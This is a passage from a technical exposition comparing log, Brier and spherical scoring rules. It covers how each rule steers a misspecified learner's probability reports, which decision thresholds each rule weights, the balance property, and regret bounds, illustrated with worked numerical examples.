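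$$-\log\sigma-\frac{1+a^2+m^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where 1 + a² is the variance of the truth. The maximum is at m = 0 and σ² = 1 + a², however far apart the peaks are.

The other two rules depend on the overlap of report and truth, ∫pq, and on how concentrated the report is, ∫q². Multiplying two bell curves and integrating gives a bell curve in the distance between their centres, with the variances added. So if φ_v(x) is the height at x of a bell with mean zero and variance v,

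$$\int pq=\tfrac12\big[\varphi_{1+\sigma^2}(m-a)+\varphi_{1+\sigma^2}(m+a)\big],\qquad \int q^2=\frac{1}{2\sqrt\pi\,\sigma}.$$

The Brier score maximises 2∫pq − ∫q², and the spherical score maximises ∫pq divided by the square root of ∫q².

If the bell sits on one of two distant peaks, the overlap with the other is negligible. The expected Brier score is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(1+\sigma^2)}}-\frac{1}{2\sqrt\pi\,\sigma},$$

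which is highest when σ²/(1 + σ²) = 2^(−1/3), or σ = 1.96. The spherical score is proportional to the square root of σ/(1 + σ²), so the best σ is 1. If the bell straddles both peaks instead, with m = 0, the best spherical fit has σ² = a² + √(a⁴ + 1), and the best Brier fit has to be found numerically. Comparing the two kinds of fit gives the following:

| Peaks at | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
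| ±3 | centre 0, σ = 3.16 | centre 0, σ = 4.11 | centre 0, σ = 4.25 |
| ±5 | centre 0, σ = 5.10 | centre 0, σ = 6.83 | one peak, σ = 1.00 |
| ±10 | centre 0, σ = 10.05 | one peak, σ = 1.96 | one peak, σ = 1.00 |

The learner's report switches to one peak when the peaks are at about ±3.4 under the spherical score and at about ±6.4 under the Brier score. Under the log score, it never switches.

The bottom row matches the common claim. The log-trained bell puts 51% of its probability between −7 and 7, where only about one observation in 740 falls. The Brier and spherical bells each cover one peak and miss the other. The Brier bell is wider than the peak it covers because the bell's total probability is 1 and the peak's is only one half. At σ = 1 the bell would be twice as tall as the peak, and at σ = 1.96 the heights almost match. The spherical score depends only on the report's shape relative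 to the truth, not on its overall height, so the spherical bell has the same width as the peak.

In the top row, the bells trained under all three rules cover both peaks, and the log score gives the narrowest one. Only about 0.1% of observations fall beyond ±6, but the log-trained bell puts 5.8% of its probability there, compared with 14% for Brier and 16% for spherical.

The Brier and spherical scores make a straddling bell wider than the log score does because they reward a low ∫q² as well as a high overlap, ∫pq. Overlap alone would make the bell narrower than the log score does, since ∫pq is greatest at σ² = a² − 1, or σ = 2.83 for peaks at ±3. But the ∫q² term discourages concentration, and widening the bell reduces it by lowering the hump in the empty middle.

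### What the learner is free to adjust

Suppose the learner can move its bell curve but must keep σ at 1. Then ∫q² is the same wherever the curve is centred. *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference* (Dawid, Musio and Ventura, 2014) notes this simplification for a wide class of proper rules. With ∫q² fixed, maximising either the Brier or the spherical score means maximising the overlap with the true distribution, so the learner's best report is the same under both.

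In *Spontaneous Clustering via Minimum γ-divergence*, Notsu, Komori and Eguchi (2013) work out when this overlap has two peaks. For two equal bell curves with standard deviation 1, it does when their centers are farther out than ±√2, or about ±1.41. So when the true curves are centered at ±3, a learner of fixed width centers its report almost exactly on one of the peaks, though it would straddle both if it could also choose its width.

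Under the log score, the fixed-width bell stays at the mean, which is zero. It gives 4.6% probability to values beyond ±2, where 84% of observations fall. The bells fitted under the Brier and spherical scores miss one peak entirely, yet they give 84% to that region. A report trained on the log score gives some density wherever the truth does, but that density can be very small.

Concentration is useful in clustering, for example. Notsu and colleagues fit a single bell curve from many starting points and treat each place where it settles as the centre of a cluster. The method does not need the number of clusters in advance. In 100 simulated runs, each with 200 points from five clusters, it found the right number almost every time.

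The starting point also matters for a learner that can adjust both centre and width. With peaks at ±10, the Brier score has a second, worse optimum, a bell straddling both peaks with σ of about 13.6. If a learner has converged under the log score, at σ = 10.05, and then trains on the Brier score in small steps, a slight shift towards either peak lowers its score and a slight widening raises it. The learner therefore widens its bell until it reaches the straddling optimum, where its expected Brier score is 0.024, although a bell on one peak would score 0.037. Switching to the spherical score has the same effect, except that σ rises to about 14.1.

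### Opposite errors in a yes/no forecast

*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) compares two forecasts of a two-outcome event that err by the same amount in opposite directions. The likelier outcome has true probability p > 1/2, and the forecasts give it probabilities p + γ and p − γ, where 0 < γ < 1 − p. The forecast p − γ is less certain, meaning that it has higher entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Machete proves that the log score ranks p − γ higher, the spherical score ranks p + γ higher, and the Brier score ranks them equally.

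For a true probability of 0.8, the regrets are:

| Rule | Regret of reporting 0.7 | Regret of reporting 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.026 | 0.044 |
| Brier, yes/no form | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Spherical | 0.0105 | 0.0074 |

A less certain forecast can score better under the log score even if its error is somewhat larger. In this example, a report of 0.7 ties with one of about 0.88 and beats one of 0.89. But if both forecasts err on the same side of the truth, the closer one scores better under all three rules. The log score therefore doesn't reward vagueness in general, since it ranks the sharper of two overly vague forecasts higher.

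The log score, which Machete describes as rewarding errors on the side of caution, can rank a less certain forecast higher even when it names the wrong outcome as more likely. If the true probability of an event is 0.6, a report of 0.9 has a log regret of 0.31 and a report of 0.3 has a log regret of 0.19. The report of 0.3 has the better expected log score, but anyone who uses it to bet on the likelier outcome will pick the wrong one.

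Machete recommends the spherical score for inflation forecasts, because overstating the chance of extreme inflation could start a panic, and the log score for British droughts, because understating the risk could leave water companies unprepared. The argument is stronger for droughts. Suppose the true chance is 5% and the forecasts are 2% and 8%. The log regret of 2% is more than twice that of 8%, at 0.016 against 0.007. The spherical score ranks 2% higher, but the regrets are close, at 0.00049 for 2% and 0.00056 for 8%, so a slightly smaller overestimate would reverse the order.

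The restriction to two outcomes is essential. Take true probabilities of (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and two reports with opposite errors, (0.50, 0.15, 0.35) and (0.30, 0.55, 0.15). The second report has lower entropy, so it is more certain. It has the better spherical score, as Machete's result suggests, but it also has the better log score, with a regret of 0.085 compared with 0.123 for the first report.

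Machete extends the results to continuous quantities under stronger assumptions. The true density must be at least as high at −x as at x for every positive x, and the error must reverse its sign between x and −x and be smaller than the true density everywhere. The bell curves fitted to two peaks do not meet these conditions, because a straddling bell has the same error at x and −x, and no two of the candidate bells have opposite errors. These results therefore do not contradict the finding that the log-trained bell can be the narrowest.

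### Where the differences come from

For yes/no events, the curvature of G, the best expected score, explains Machete's ordering. Differentiating the regret with respect to the report gives the error times the curvature at the report, so the total regret is

$$d(p,q)=\int_p^q (u-p)\,G''(u)\,du.$$

A report's regret adds up the curvature along the way from the truth to the report, with more weight on the parts farther from the truth. The curvatures are:

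| Rule | G″(u) | At u = 0.5 | At u = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1/[u(1 − u)] | 4 | 11.1 |
| Brier, yes/no form | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Spherical | [u² + (1 − u)²]^(−3/2) | 2.83 | 1.35 |

An error towards certainty crosses a region of higher curvature than an equal error towards one half under the log score, and a region of lower curvature under the spherical score. The Brier score has the same curvature in both directions.

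With more outcomes, it also matters where the misplaced probability goes. The log regret has no term for outcomes that never happen. Probability placed on them increases the regret only by leaving less for outcomes that do happen, and the increase depends on the proportion removed. In an extreme example from Theis and colleagues, a mixture follows an excellent image model 1% of the time and produces noise the other 99%. Almost all its samples are useless, but its log score for any real image falls short of the original model's by at most log 100, or 4.61. That is small compared with the differences between models' scores, which can be in the thousands for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

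By contrast, the log score's penalty for omitting a possible outcome has no upper limit. Jewson and colleagues describe this as a large weight on the tails of the distribution, and warn that the best KL fit can be poor in the centre, where most of the probability is. This happens in the pump example, where the log-trained report gives half its probability to an outcome that never occurs.

The Brier and spherical scores square the reported probabilities, so probability spread thinly over many labels has very little effect on them. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, consider a target that gives 0.901 to one of 100 labels and 0.001 to each of the others. A report that gives the most likely label probability 1 leaves out 99 possible labels, so its log regret is infinite, but its Brier regret is 0.0099 and its spherical regret is about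 0.00005.

Thinly spread probability can also be cheap to add. Suppose one outcome is certain, and compare a report that gives it 90% and a single rival 10% with a report that gives it 1% and spreads 99% evenly over a million other outcomes:

| Rule | Regret with 90% on the truth, 10% on one rival | Regret with 1% on the truth, 99% spread over a million |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.105 | 4.61 |
| Brier, general form | 0.020 | 0.98 |
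| Spherical | 0.0061 | 0.0049 |

The spherical score ranks the second report higher. The 1% is by far the largest entry in the reported list, so the list, viewed as a vector, points almost exactly towards the truth. This rule, which makes learners abandon a whole peak in one model class, can make them spread 99% of their probability over impossible outcomes in another. The Brier score penalises the second report heavily, but mostly for giving the true outcome too little probability rather than for giving the rest to impossible ones.

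### The family of rules from log to Brier

The log and Brier scores belong to a single family of strictly proper rules, indexed by a power β:

$$S_\beta(q,i)=\frac{(1+\beta)\,q_i^{\beta}-1}{\beta}-\sum_j q_j^{1+\beta}.$$

At β = 1 this is the general form of the Brier score, minus a constant. As β approaches zero, (q^β − 1)/β approaches log q, and the remaining terms cancel because the probabilities sum to one, which leaves the log score. The family's regret is the density power divergence, up to scale, and *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) calls the rule the Tsallis score. Both that paper and Shao and colleagues use β + 1 as the parameter, so their log score is at 1 and their Brier score at 2.

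The best expected score in this family has a curvature proportional to q^(β−1) in the direction of each probability q. For the log score (β = 0), this is 1/q. As β rises to 1, the curvature varies less with q, until it is the same for every probability. Buja and colleagues describe β as controlling sensitivity to tails, with larger values making the rule less sensitive. Values below zero make it even more sensitive than the log score. When β is −1 or lower, according to Buja and colleagues, a model's density needs lighter tails than a bell curve.

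The infinite penalty disappears when β is above zero. With β = 0.1, a forecaster who is certain of one outcome and sees another scores −11. A forecaster would get the same score under the log rule by giving the outcome that occurred a probability of about 1 in 60,000.

The penalty for every omission can become finite before a learner's best report starts to concentrate. In the pump example, the penalties are finite well before β reaches about 0.69, but the fair coin remains the best choice until then. Above that value, the best report increasingly favours either both pumps running or both stopping. At β = 1 it is the Brier report, which is (0.62, 0.33, 0.04) or its mirror image.

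For a bell of fixed width, Notsu and colleagues give the exact condition. If the bell and both peaks have standard deviation 1, the best fit moves off the centre when

$$a>\sqrt{1+\frac1\beta}.$$

With peaks at ±3, any power above 1/8 makes the learner abandon one of the peaks, and with peaks at ±10, any power above about 0.01 does. Any rule in this family with a power above zero has this effect if the peaks are far enough apart, however close the rule is to the log score.

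The spherical score belongs to a parallel family, the pseudospherical rules, which divide a power of the reported probability by a matching measure of the size of the whole list. *Affine Invariant Divergences associated with Composite Scores and its Applications* (2013) notes that the regrets of both families approach KL divergence as the power goes to zero. When the learner's bell curve has a fixed width, the two families lead to the same report at every power, for the same reason that the Brier and spherical scores do.

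Intermediate powers let statisticians adjust the trade-off between covering and concentrating. *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (2026) uses the power family to compare predictive models by their distance from the process that generated the data. If none of the candidate models is correct, their ranking can change with the power.

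## Which decision thresholds each rule protects

Elliott and colleagues imagine a storm forecast read by fishermen and restaurant owners in a coastal town. A fisherman who stays ashore for a storm that never comes loses a day's catch, but one who sails into a storm may lose the boat. A restaurant owner who expects a storm cuts the day's staff, and regrets it if the weather is fine. The fisherman should therefore stay ashore even when the probability of a storm is fairly low, while the restaurant owner should cut staff only when it is high.

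Let c be the loss from a false alarm and 1 − c the loss from a missed event, scaled so that the two add up to one. If the event has true probability p, the expected loss is (1 − p)c from acting and p(1 − c) from not acting. Acting has the lower expected loss exactly when p is above c, so c is the user's decision threshold. The fisherman might have a threshold of 0.25 and the restaurant owner one of 0.75.

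Users see only the report q, and they act if it is above c. They decide correctly whenever p and q are on the same side of c. If c lies between them, the average loss from the wrong decision is |p − c| higher than from the right one. Suppose the true chance of a storm is 0.2 and the forecast is 0.4. The fisherman stays ashore, and his average loss is 0.20 instead of the 0.15 it would have been if he had sailed, a difference of 0.05. The restaurant owner opens as usual and has no extra loss. A forecast of 0.7 would have led both to the same decisions.

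### From users to scoring rules

One user's costs amount to a scoring rule. A report at or below c scores −(1 − c) if the event occurs, and a report above c scores −c if it does not. The rule is proper because no report has a higher expected score than the true probability. It is not strictly proper because every report on the same side of c as the true probability has the same expected score.

Now add up the costs of many users, giving those with threshold c a weight w(c). When the event occurs, the users with thresholds above q have failed to act. When it does not, those with thresholds below q have acted for nothing. The total scores are

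$$S(q,1)=-\int_q^1(1-c)\,w(c)\,dc,\qquad S(q,0)=-\int_0^q c\,w(c)\,dc.$$

The truth is the best report for every user at once, so it is the best report for the total, whatever the weights.

The converse is more surprising: every proper rule for yes/no events has this form, up to amounts that depend only on the outcome. For smooth rules, *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof. Write s₁(q) and s₀(q) for the rewards when the event does and does not occur. Since the expected score is highest at q = p, its slope there must be zero:

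$$p\,s_1'(p)+(1-p)\,s_0'(p)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{s_1'(p)}{1-p}=-\frac{s_0'(p)}{p}.$$

If w(p) denotes this common ratio, then s₁ has slope (1 − q)w(q) and s₀ has slope −q·w(q), and integrating these slopes gives the two formulas above. The ratio can't be negative, because moving a report towards what happened never lowers the reward under a proper rule.

Shuford, Albert and Massengill found the result for smooth rules in 1966. Mark Schervish proved it in general in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), including for rules that put positive weight on a single threshold. For example, the rule that gives a score of 1 when the outcome rated most likely occurs puts all its weight on c = 0.5.

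The Brier score in its yes/no form has w(c) = 2. For a forecast of 0.7, the integrals come to −0.09 if it rains and −0.49 if it stays dry, the same scores as before. The weight w is also the curvature of G, the best expected score, so the regret formula in the previous section now has a practical meaning:

$$d(p,q)=\int_{\text{between }p\text{ and }q}|p-c|\;w(c)\,dc.$$

Regret is the total harm to the users whose thresholds lie between the truth and the report. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checks this in a simulated betting game, where the weighted sum of users' avoidable costs matches the loss in log score to four decimal places.

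A rule is strictly proper if it gives some weight to every interval of thresholds, however short. Otherwise it does not penalize some misreports. If no user has a threshold above 0.2, for example, reports of 0.3 and 0.9 lead to the same decisions. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that restricting a strictly proper rule to a range of thresholds leaves it proper but not strictly proper.

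### The weights of the three rules

The table extends the curvatures given in the previous section to thresholds near zero, with values relative to the weight at c = 0.5.

| Rule | Weight | c = 0.5 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1/[c(1 − c)] | 1 | 2.8 | 25 | 250 |
| Brier | constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spherical | [c² + (1 − c)²]^(−3/2) | 1 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

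All three are symmetric around 0.5, so the values at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 match those at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Under the log score, thresholds between 0.1% and 1% have slightly more total weight than those between 10% and 50%. The spherical score gives the most weight to thresholds near 50%, which MacKay suggests might suit telling slightly biased coins apart.

In the harbour example, where two flags must cover storm probabilities of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.45, the weights determine which skippers the flags serve best. The log-trained office's flags mean 1% and 32.5%. Skippers with thresholds below 20% always make the right decision, but those with thresholds between 20% and 45% make the wrong one on a third of mornings. The Brier-trained office's flags mean 10.5% and 45%. With these flags, skippers with thresholds between 1% and 20% make the wrong decision on a third of mornings, and those with thresholds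 above 20% always make the right one.

Nothing requires the weights to be symmetric. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, study a family with

$$w(c)=c^{\,a-1}(1-c)^{\,b-1},$$

the formula for a beta distribution without its normalising constant. The log score has a = b = 0 and the Brier score a = b = 1. Boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers, implicitly uses a = b = −1/2, which stresses extreme thresholds even more than the log score does. The spherical score is not in the family. As a and b grow in a fixed ratio, the weight gathers around the single threshold a/(a + b).

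*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) applies this family to language-model agents that estimate at each step how likely they are to succeed at the task. Besides the log and Brier scores, it uses the rule with a = 2 and b = 4, which gives the most weight to thresholds near one quarter. These thresholds matter if, for example, a person takes over when the estimated chance of success falls below about one quarter.

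Measures that weren't designed as scoring rules can also imply weights on thresholds. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), Hand independently rediscovered the threshold representation and used it to criticise the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well a classifier ranks cases. For a calibrated classifier, this area amounts to an average over thresholds with weights that few users would choose.

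The weights describe which errors a rule counts most heavily, but they are not a guarantee for users whose thresholds are unknown. *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (Painsky and Wornell, 2018) proves such a guarantee for the log score.

### The balance that a best approximation strikes

A learner with too few parameters cannot remove all its errors, so it trades them against one another. The regret formula gives the terms of the trade. Moving a report q slightly changes its regret at the rate (q − p)w(q), and moving a parameter θ changes each report according to its sensitivity to θ. At the best approximation, no small change in θ helps, so

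$$\sum_x \pi_x\,\big(p_x-q_x\big)\;w(q_x)\;\frac{\partial q_x}{\partial\theta}=0,$$

where π_x is how common situation x is. Each error counts in proportion to the weight at the report and to the report's sensitivity, and the errors must cancel. There is one such equation for each parameter. They can fail if the best value of a parameter is at the edge of its permitted range, and a merely local optimum satisfies them too.

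Suppose the learner's output is logistic and includes an intercept, an adjustable constant that it adds before applying the S-shaped curve. The sensitivity of q to this constant is q(1 − q). Under the log score the weight is 1/[q(1 − q)], so the product is 1 in every situation, and the condition becomes

$$\sum_x\pi_x\,p_x=\sum_x\pi_x\,q_x.$$

Under the log score, the average report equals the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, however badly the curve fits. This also holds for a large neural network with a logistic output and an intercept, if training has converged and only the log score affects the intercept. Under the Brier score, each error is multiplied by 2q(1 − q), so errors count for less when the report q is near 0 or 1, and the average report can differ from the base rate.

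Take three equally common situations, x = 0, 1 and 2, and a logistic curve with a slope and an intercept:

| Situation | True probability | Log-trained report | Brier-trained report |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.0007 |
| x = 1 | 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| x = 2 | 0.80 | 0.758 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.284 |

The Brier-trained curve is almost exactly right at x = 1 and x = 2, but it reports 0.07% for a 5% risk in the third situation. That error hardly affects the balance, because q(1 − q) is only 0.0007 there, compared with 0.16 at x = 2. Over 3,000 cases, the event occurs about 900 times. The Brier-trained reports add up to 852 and the log-trained reports to 900, but no log-trained report is as close to the truth as the Brier-trained reports at x = 1 and x = 2.

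The total matters a great deal to an insurer. *The Balance Property* (Wüthrich, 2026) describes the equivalent requirement in pricing, that the premiums from a fitted model add up to the claims in the data. Wüthrich stresses that this result depends only on the fitting procedure, so it holds whatever process generated the claims, provided the output curve matches the score. Where they do not match, insurers usually shift the intercept after fitting until the totals agree. Wüthrich proves that imposing the requirement during fitting gives more precise estimates in large samples, assuming the model is otherwise correct.

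Buja and colleagues show that every strictly proper rule has one matching output curve, up to shifts and stretches, that makes weight times sensitivity constant. For the Brier score, this curve is a straight line. A learner whose reports are linear in its inputs will therefore report the right average when trained on the Brier score, but some of its reports may fall below 0 or above 1.

### Ten safeguards

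In the next example, a plant has ten safeguards against a severe fault. When the fault occurs, each safeguard fails with probability 0.5, and all ten fail together with probability 0.05. The learner wrongly assumes that the failures are independent. Its only parameter is t, the probability that a given safeguard fails, so it must report t¹⁰ for the probability that all ten fail. Half the questions it gets are about a single safeguard, and half are about all ten.

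| Question | Truth | Log-trained | Brier-trained | Spherical-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will this safeguard fail? | 0.50 | 0.640 | 0.501 | 0.500 |
| Will all ten fail? | 0.05 | 0.0115 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

With t = 0.5, the learner would be exactly right about a single safeguard but report about one in a thousand for a joint failure. Raising t slightly has little effect on that report, because its sensitivity to t, 10t⁹, is only 0.02. Under the Brier score, the product of error, weight and sensitivity is 0.0019, so the learner barely changes t. Under the log score, the weight at one in a thousand is about 1,000 instead of 2, and the product is 0.98. So the learner raises t until its growing error about single safeguards balances the remaining error about joint failure.

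Suppose an emergency planner prepares an evacuation if the reported probability that all ten safeguards will fail is above 0.01. The true probability is 0.05, so the planner should prepare. The log-trained learner reports 0.0115, which leads to the right decision, but the Brier-trained learner reports 0.0010, which leads to the wrong one. Now suppose a maintenance manager replaces a safeguard if its reported probability of failing is above 0.6. The true probability is 0.5, so the manager should leave it alone. The Brier-trained report leads to the right decision, but the log-trained learner reports 0.640, so the manager would replace the safeguard unnecessarily.

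| User | Who is misled | Harm if the two costs sum to one | Harm if a false alarm costs one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, c = 0.01 | with Brier training | 0.04 | 4.0 |
| Manager, c = 0.6 | with log training | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The first column of harms lists |p − c|, which makes the manager's mistake two and a half times as bad as the planner's. That measure scales each decision's two costs to sum to one, so a needless evacuation costs the planner only 0.01, while a needless replacement costs the manager 0.6. If each false alarm instead costs one unit, a missed disaster costs the planner 99 units and a missed failure costs the manager two thirds of a unit. On that scale, the planner's mistake is 24 times as bad as the manager's.

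The choice of unit for costs doesn't affect any user's decision, but it does affect a weight function, because a weight function compares users. Elliott and colleagues interpret w(c) as the density of thresholds among the people whom the forecaster wants to inform. This interpretation fits a population in which the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss have the same sum for everyone. If instead false alarms cost everyone the same, a user with threshold c gets weight c times w(c), which is 1/(1 − c) for the log score and 2c for the Brier score. Log training then gives similar weights to all users with low thresholds, while Brier training gives a user with a threshold of 1% a fiftieth of the weight of one with a threshold of 50%.

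The unit used to measure harm can even change which learner does less harm overall. Suppose users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each user's costs sum to one, the average harm per question is 0.0053 with the log-trained reports and 0.0006 with the Brier-trained ones. If a false alarm costs one, the averages are 0.026 and 0.073, respectively.

The log-trained report helps only some of the people concerned with joint failure. A planner with a threshold of 2% should also prepare, but won't under either report because both are below 2%. Log training improves decisions for planners with thresholds between 0.1% and 1.15% but worsens them for managers with thresholds between 50% and 64%.

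### Four simulated learners

Elliott and colleagues measured such effects in four simulated processes, including the two described earlier. The learner was again a logistic curve whose slope was its only free parameter. In each process, the true log odds depended on x in a way the learner could not reproduce. Besides symmetric rules, they tried one with weight 1/c, which stresses low thresholds, and one with weight 1/(1 − c), which stresses high ones.

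| True log odds | Range of x | Log | Brier | Spherical | Weight 1/c | Weight 1/(1 − c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5x + 0.2x³ | −2.5 to 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| −0.5x + 0.2x² | −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.33 | −0.64 |
| −0.5x + 0.2x³ | −1 to 4 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| √x | 0 to 10 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.41 |

The choice of rule makes almost no difference in the first row, which a theorem in the same paper partly explains. The theorem assumes that the distribution of x is symmetric about zero and that the probabilities at x and −x add up to one for both the true and fitted curves. Under these assumptions, moving from the log score towards the rule with weight 1/c leaves the slope unchanged if and only if the learner's overestimates and underestimates, suitably weighted, cancel on each side of zero.

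The balance condition shows why they cancel. The errors at x and −x are equal and opposite, and so are the effects of the slope on the log odds, so the product of error and effect is the same at both points. The log score counts each product fully. The rule with weight 1/c multiplies it by 1 − q, and the values of 1 − q at x and −x add up to one. Each pair therefore counts half as much as under the log score, so the same slope satisfies the balance condition under both rules.

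This argument does not apply to the Brier score, whose factor 2q(1 − q) varies from pair to pair. The log, Brier and spherical slopes are close in the first row because all the fitted reports lie between about 0.37 and 0.63, where these factors vary little.

In the second row, the inputs are still symmetric but the true curve is not. A rule that treats yes and no alike gives the same factor at x and −x, so the slope depends only on how the true probability differs between the two points. A logistic curve can fit that difference closely, and the three symmetric rules again agree. The two asymmetric rules do not, and each leads to more correct decisions at thresholds it weights more heavily, between 0.2 and 0.4 for weight 1/c and between 0.6 and 0.8 for weight 1/(1 − c). Compared with log training, each changes about 5% of decisions at a threshold of 0.6 and 12% at 0.7.

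When the inputs are not symmetric, as in the last two rows, every choice of rule affects decisions. Replacing the log score with another symmetric rule changes up to 15% of decisions in the third process and up to about 17.5% in the fourth. The fitted slopes imply that the spherical score causes these largest changes, at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9. Switching from log to Brier changes at most about 8% and 13% of decisions at the same thresholds.

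These figures describe learners with practically unlimited data. Elliott and colleagues also trained learners on windows of 120 observations and scored the next forecast, repeating this 100 times per simulated run. For each rule, they compared a learner trained on that rule with one trained on the log score, judging both by the rule in question. The matched learner won more than half the runs in 13 of 20 comparisons. In the third process, it won 75% of runs under the Brier score and 82% under the spherical score. In the fourth, it won only 47% and 52%, although it has a clear advantage with unlimited data. The middle 80% of the spherical slopes in that process spanned 1.58 across samples, compared with 0.23 for the log slopes. A matched learner may still lose if it has too little data to get close to the best fit under its rule.

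### Accuracy near certainty

The order of the slopes reverses between the last two processes. Among the log, Brier and spherical scores, the log score gives the steepest curve and the boldest reports in the third process, but the flattest curve and the most cautious reports in the fourth. This reversal is hard to reconcile with the idea that log training protects users by making forecasts cautious.

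The balance condition explains both cases. With a logistic curve and the log score, each error is weighted in proportion to x alone. Brier training multiplies that weight by q(1 − q), which shrinks as the report q approaches 1, and spherical training reduces the weight of errors near 1 even more. The rules therefore differ in how much errors in confident reports affect the slope.

In the third process, the true probability dips below one half for small positive x and then climbs almost to 1. The fitted curve is too high in the middle and too low at the top. Log training gives the top more influence, and correcting the error there requires a steeper curve. In the fourth process, the true probability rises quickly and then levels off, reaching only 96% at x = 10. The fitted curve is too low in the middle and too high at the top, so correcting the error at the top requires a flatter curve.

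Users' decisions show the same pattern. The fitted slopes imply these shares of wrong decisions:

| Process and threshold | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, c = 0.7 | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| Third, c = 0.9 | 21% | 28% | 28% |
| Fourth, c = 0.7 | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Fourth, c = 0.9 | 3% | 10% | 15% |

Of these three rules, the log score is best for users with a threshold of 0.9 in both processes, and the spherical score is best for users with a threshold of 0.7. In the third process, the reports are too low, so users with the 0.9 threshold fail to act when they should. In the fourth, the Brier-trained and spherical-trained reports are too high, so these users act when they should not. Log training reduces both kinds of mistake.

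Log training may not reduce wrong decisions to an acceptable level. In the fourth process, a user with a threshold of 0.95 still decides wrongly 18% of the time with log training, compared with 35% with Brier training and 41% with spherical training. Buja and colleagues warn that because the log score emphasizes both extremes, it can even lead to poor decisions at both, since a single slope may not fit both ends at once.

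Machete showed that, of two forecasts with opposite errors, the log score ranks the less certain one higher. That result still holds, but it compares two forecasts of one event. A learner with a single curve must choose between errors in different situations, and making its report more accurate where the event is nearly certain can require more confident reports everywhere else.

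## Choosing a rule for known and unknown users

Different training rules suit different users, so a forecaster who knows how a user will judge the forecasts has reason to train on that user's rule. With unlimited data, the learner then converges to the member of its class that scores best under that rule. When the users are unknown, the usual argument favours the log score, because regret under the log score bounds regret under many other rules.

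### A ceiling on regret

Painsky and Wornell prove this ceiling for yes/no events. They consider losses, meaning scores with the sign reversed, that are strictly proper, smooth, convex in the report and zero for a perfect forecast, with a technical condition at 0 and 1. For every such loss there is a constant C with

$$d(p,q)\;\le\; C\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}\qquad\text{for all } p \text{ and } q.$$

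The weight functions show why. Convexity limits how fast the weight can change with the threshold:

$$-\frac1c\;\le\;\frac{w'(c)}{w(c)}\;\le\;\frac1{1-c}.$$

The weight can therefore be at most w(½)/(2c) for c below ½ and w(½)/(2(1 − c)) for c above ½. Both limits are at most w(½)/2 times the log score's weight, 1/[c(1 − c)]. Regret is the integral of |p − c|w(c) over the thresholds c between the truth p and the report, so if a rule's weight is never more than C times the log score's, its regret is also at most C times the log score's.

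For the Brier score, the theorem gives KL ≥ (p − q)². Comparing the weights directly gives a stronger bound. The Brier weight is 2 and the log weight is at least 4, so KL ≥ 2(p − q)², which is the yes/no case of Pinsker's inequality, a much older result. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function*, acknowledge that Pinsker's inequality is tighter than their squared-error bound for several outcomes, and present their result as an extension to other rules.

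The spherical loss is not convex when the outcome that occurred had a reported probability below about 0.36, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The bound still holds, because the spherical weight is at most 0.71 times the log weight. The bound fails for the rule implicit in boosting, whose weight grows faster than the log score's near 0 and 1. If the true probability is 0.05 and the report is 0.0001, the regret is 9.1 and the KL divergence is 0.26. The ratio of regret to KL divergence grows without limit as the report approaches zero. The 2018 paper gives a constant for this loss, but the loss is not convex and no constant works.

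A user with a single threshold also falls outside the theorem, because the loss jumps at that threshold. But if the user's losses from the two possible errors sum to one, a wrong decision adds at most |p − q| to the expected loss, which, by Pinsker's inequality, is at most the square root of half the KL divergence.

The plant with ten safeguards, where the learner wrongly assumes independent failures, is a good test of what the ceiling is worth. Summed over the two questions, the errors are:

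| Learner | Squared error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Log-trained | 0.021 | 0.076 |
| Brier-trained | 0.0024 | 0.148 |

Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the log-trained learner's squared error is at most 0.038. That limit is easy to meet, since even a forecaster who was exactly right about single safeguards but put the chance of joint failure at 24% instead of 5% would meet it. The Brier-trained learner's squared error is about a ninth as large as the log-trained learner's, but its KL divergence is nearly twice as large, so each learner does clearly worse on the other's measure.

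If the model class contains the truth, more data drives the KL divergence to zero, along with every regret it bounds. Under misspecification, the divergence stops at some positive value. The theorem then bounds a user's regret by a multiple of that value, but doesn't show how that regret compares with the best the class could have achieved for that user. Painsky and Wornell also tested their inequality in an experiment that kept the report at least a minimum distance from the truth. The bound held, and they describe the log-optimal report as an approximate solution for other rules, though not a tight one.

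The ceiling also doesn't make the log-trained learner safer for the user who does worst, because which learner is safer depends on how costs are scaled. If each user's costs sum to one, the most that any user can lose through a wrong decision in the safeguards example is 0.14 with the log-trained reports and 0.049 with the Brier-trained ones. If a false alarm costs every user one unit, the figures are 3.3 and 49. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either scale, because multiplying a user's costs also multiplies C.

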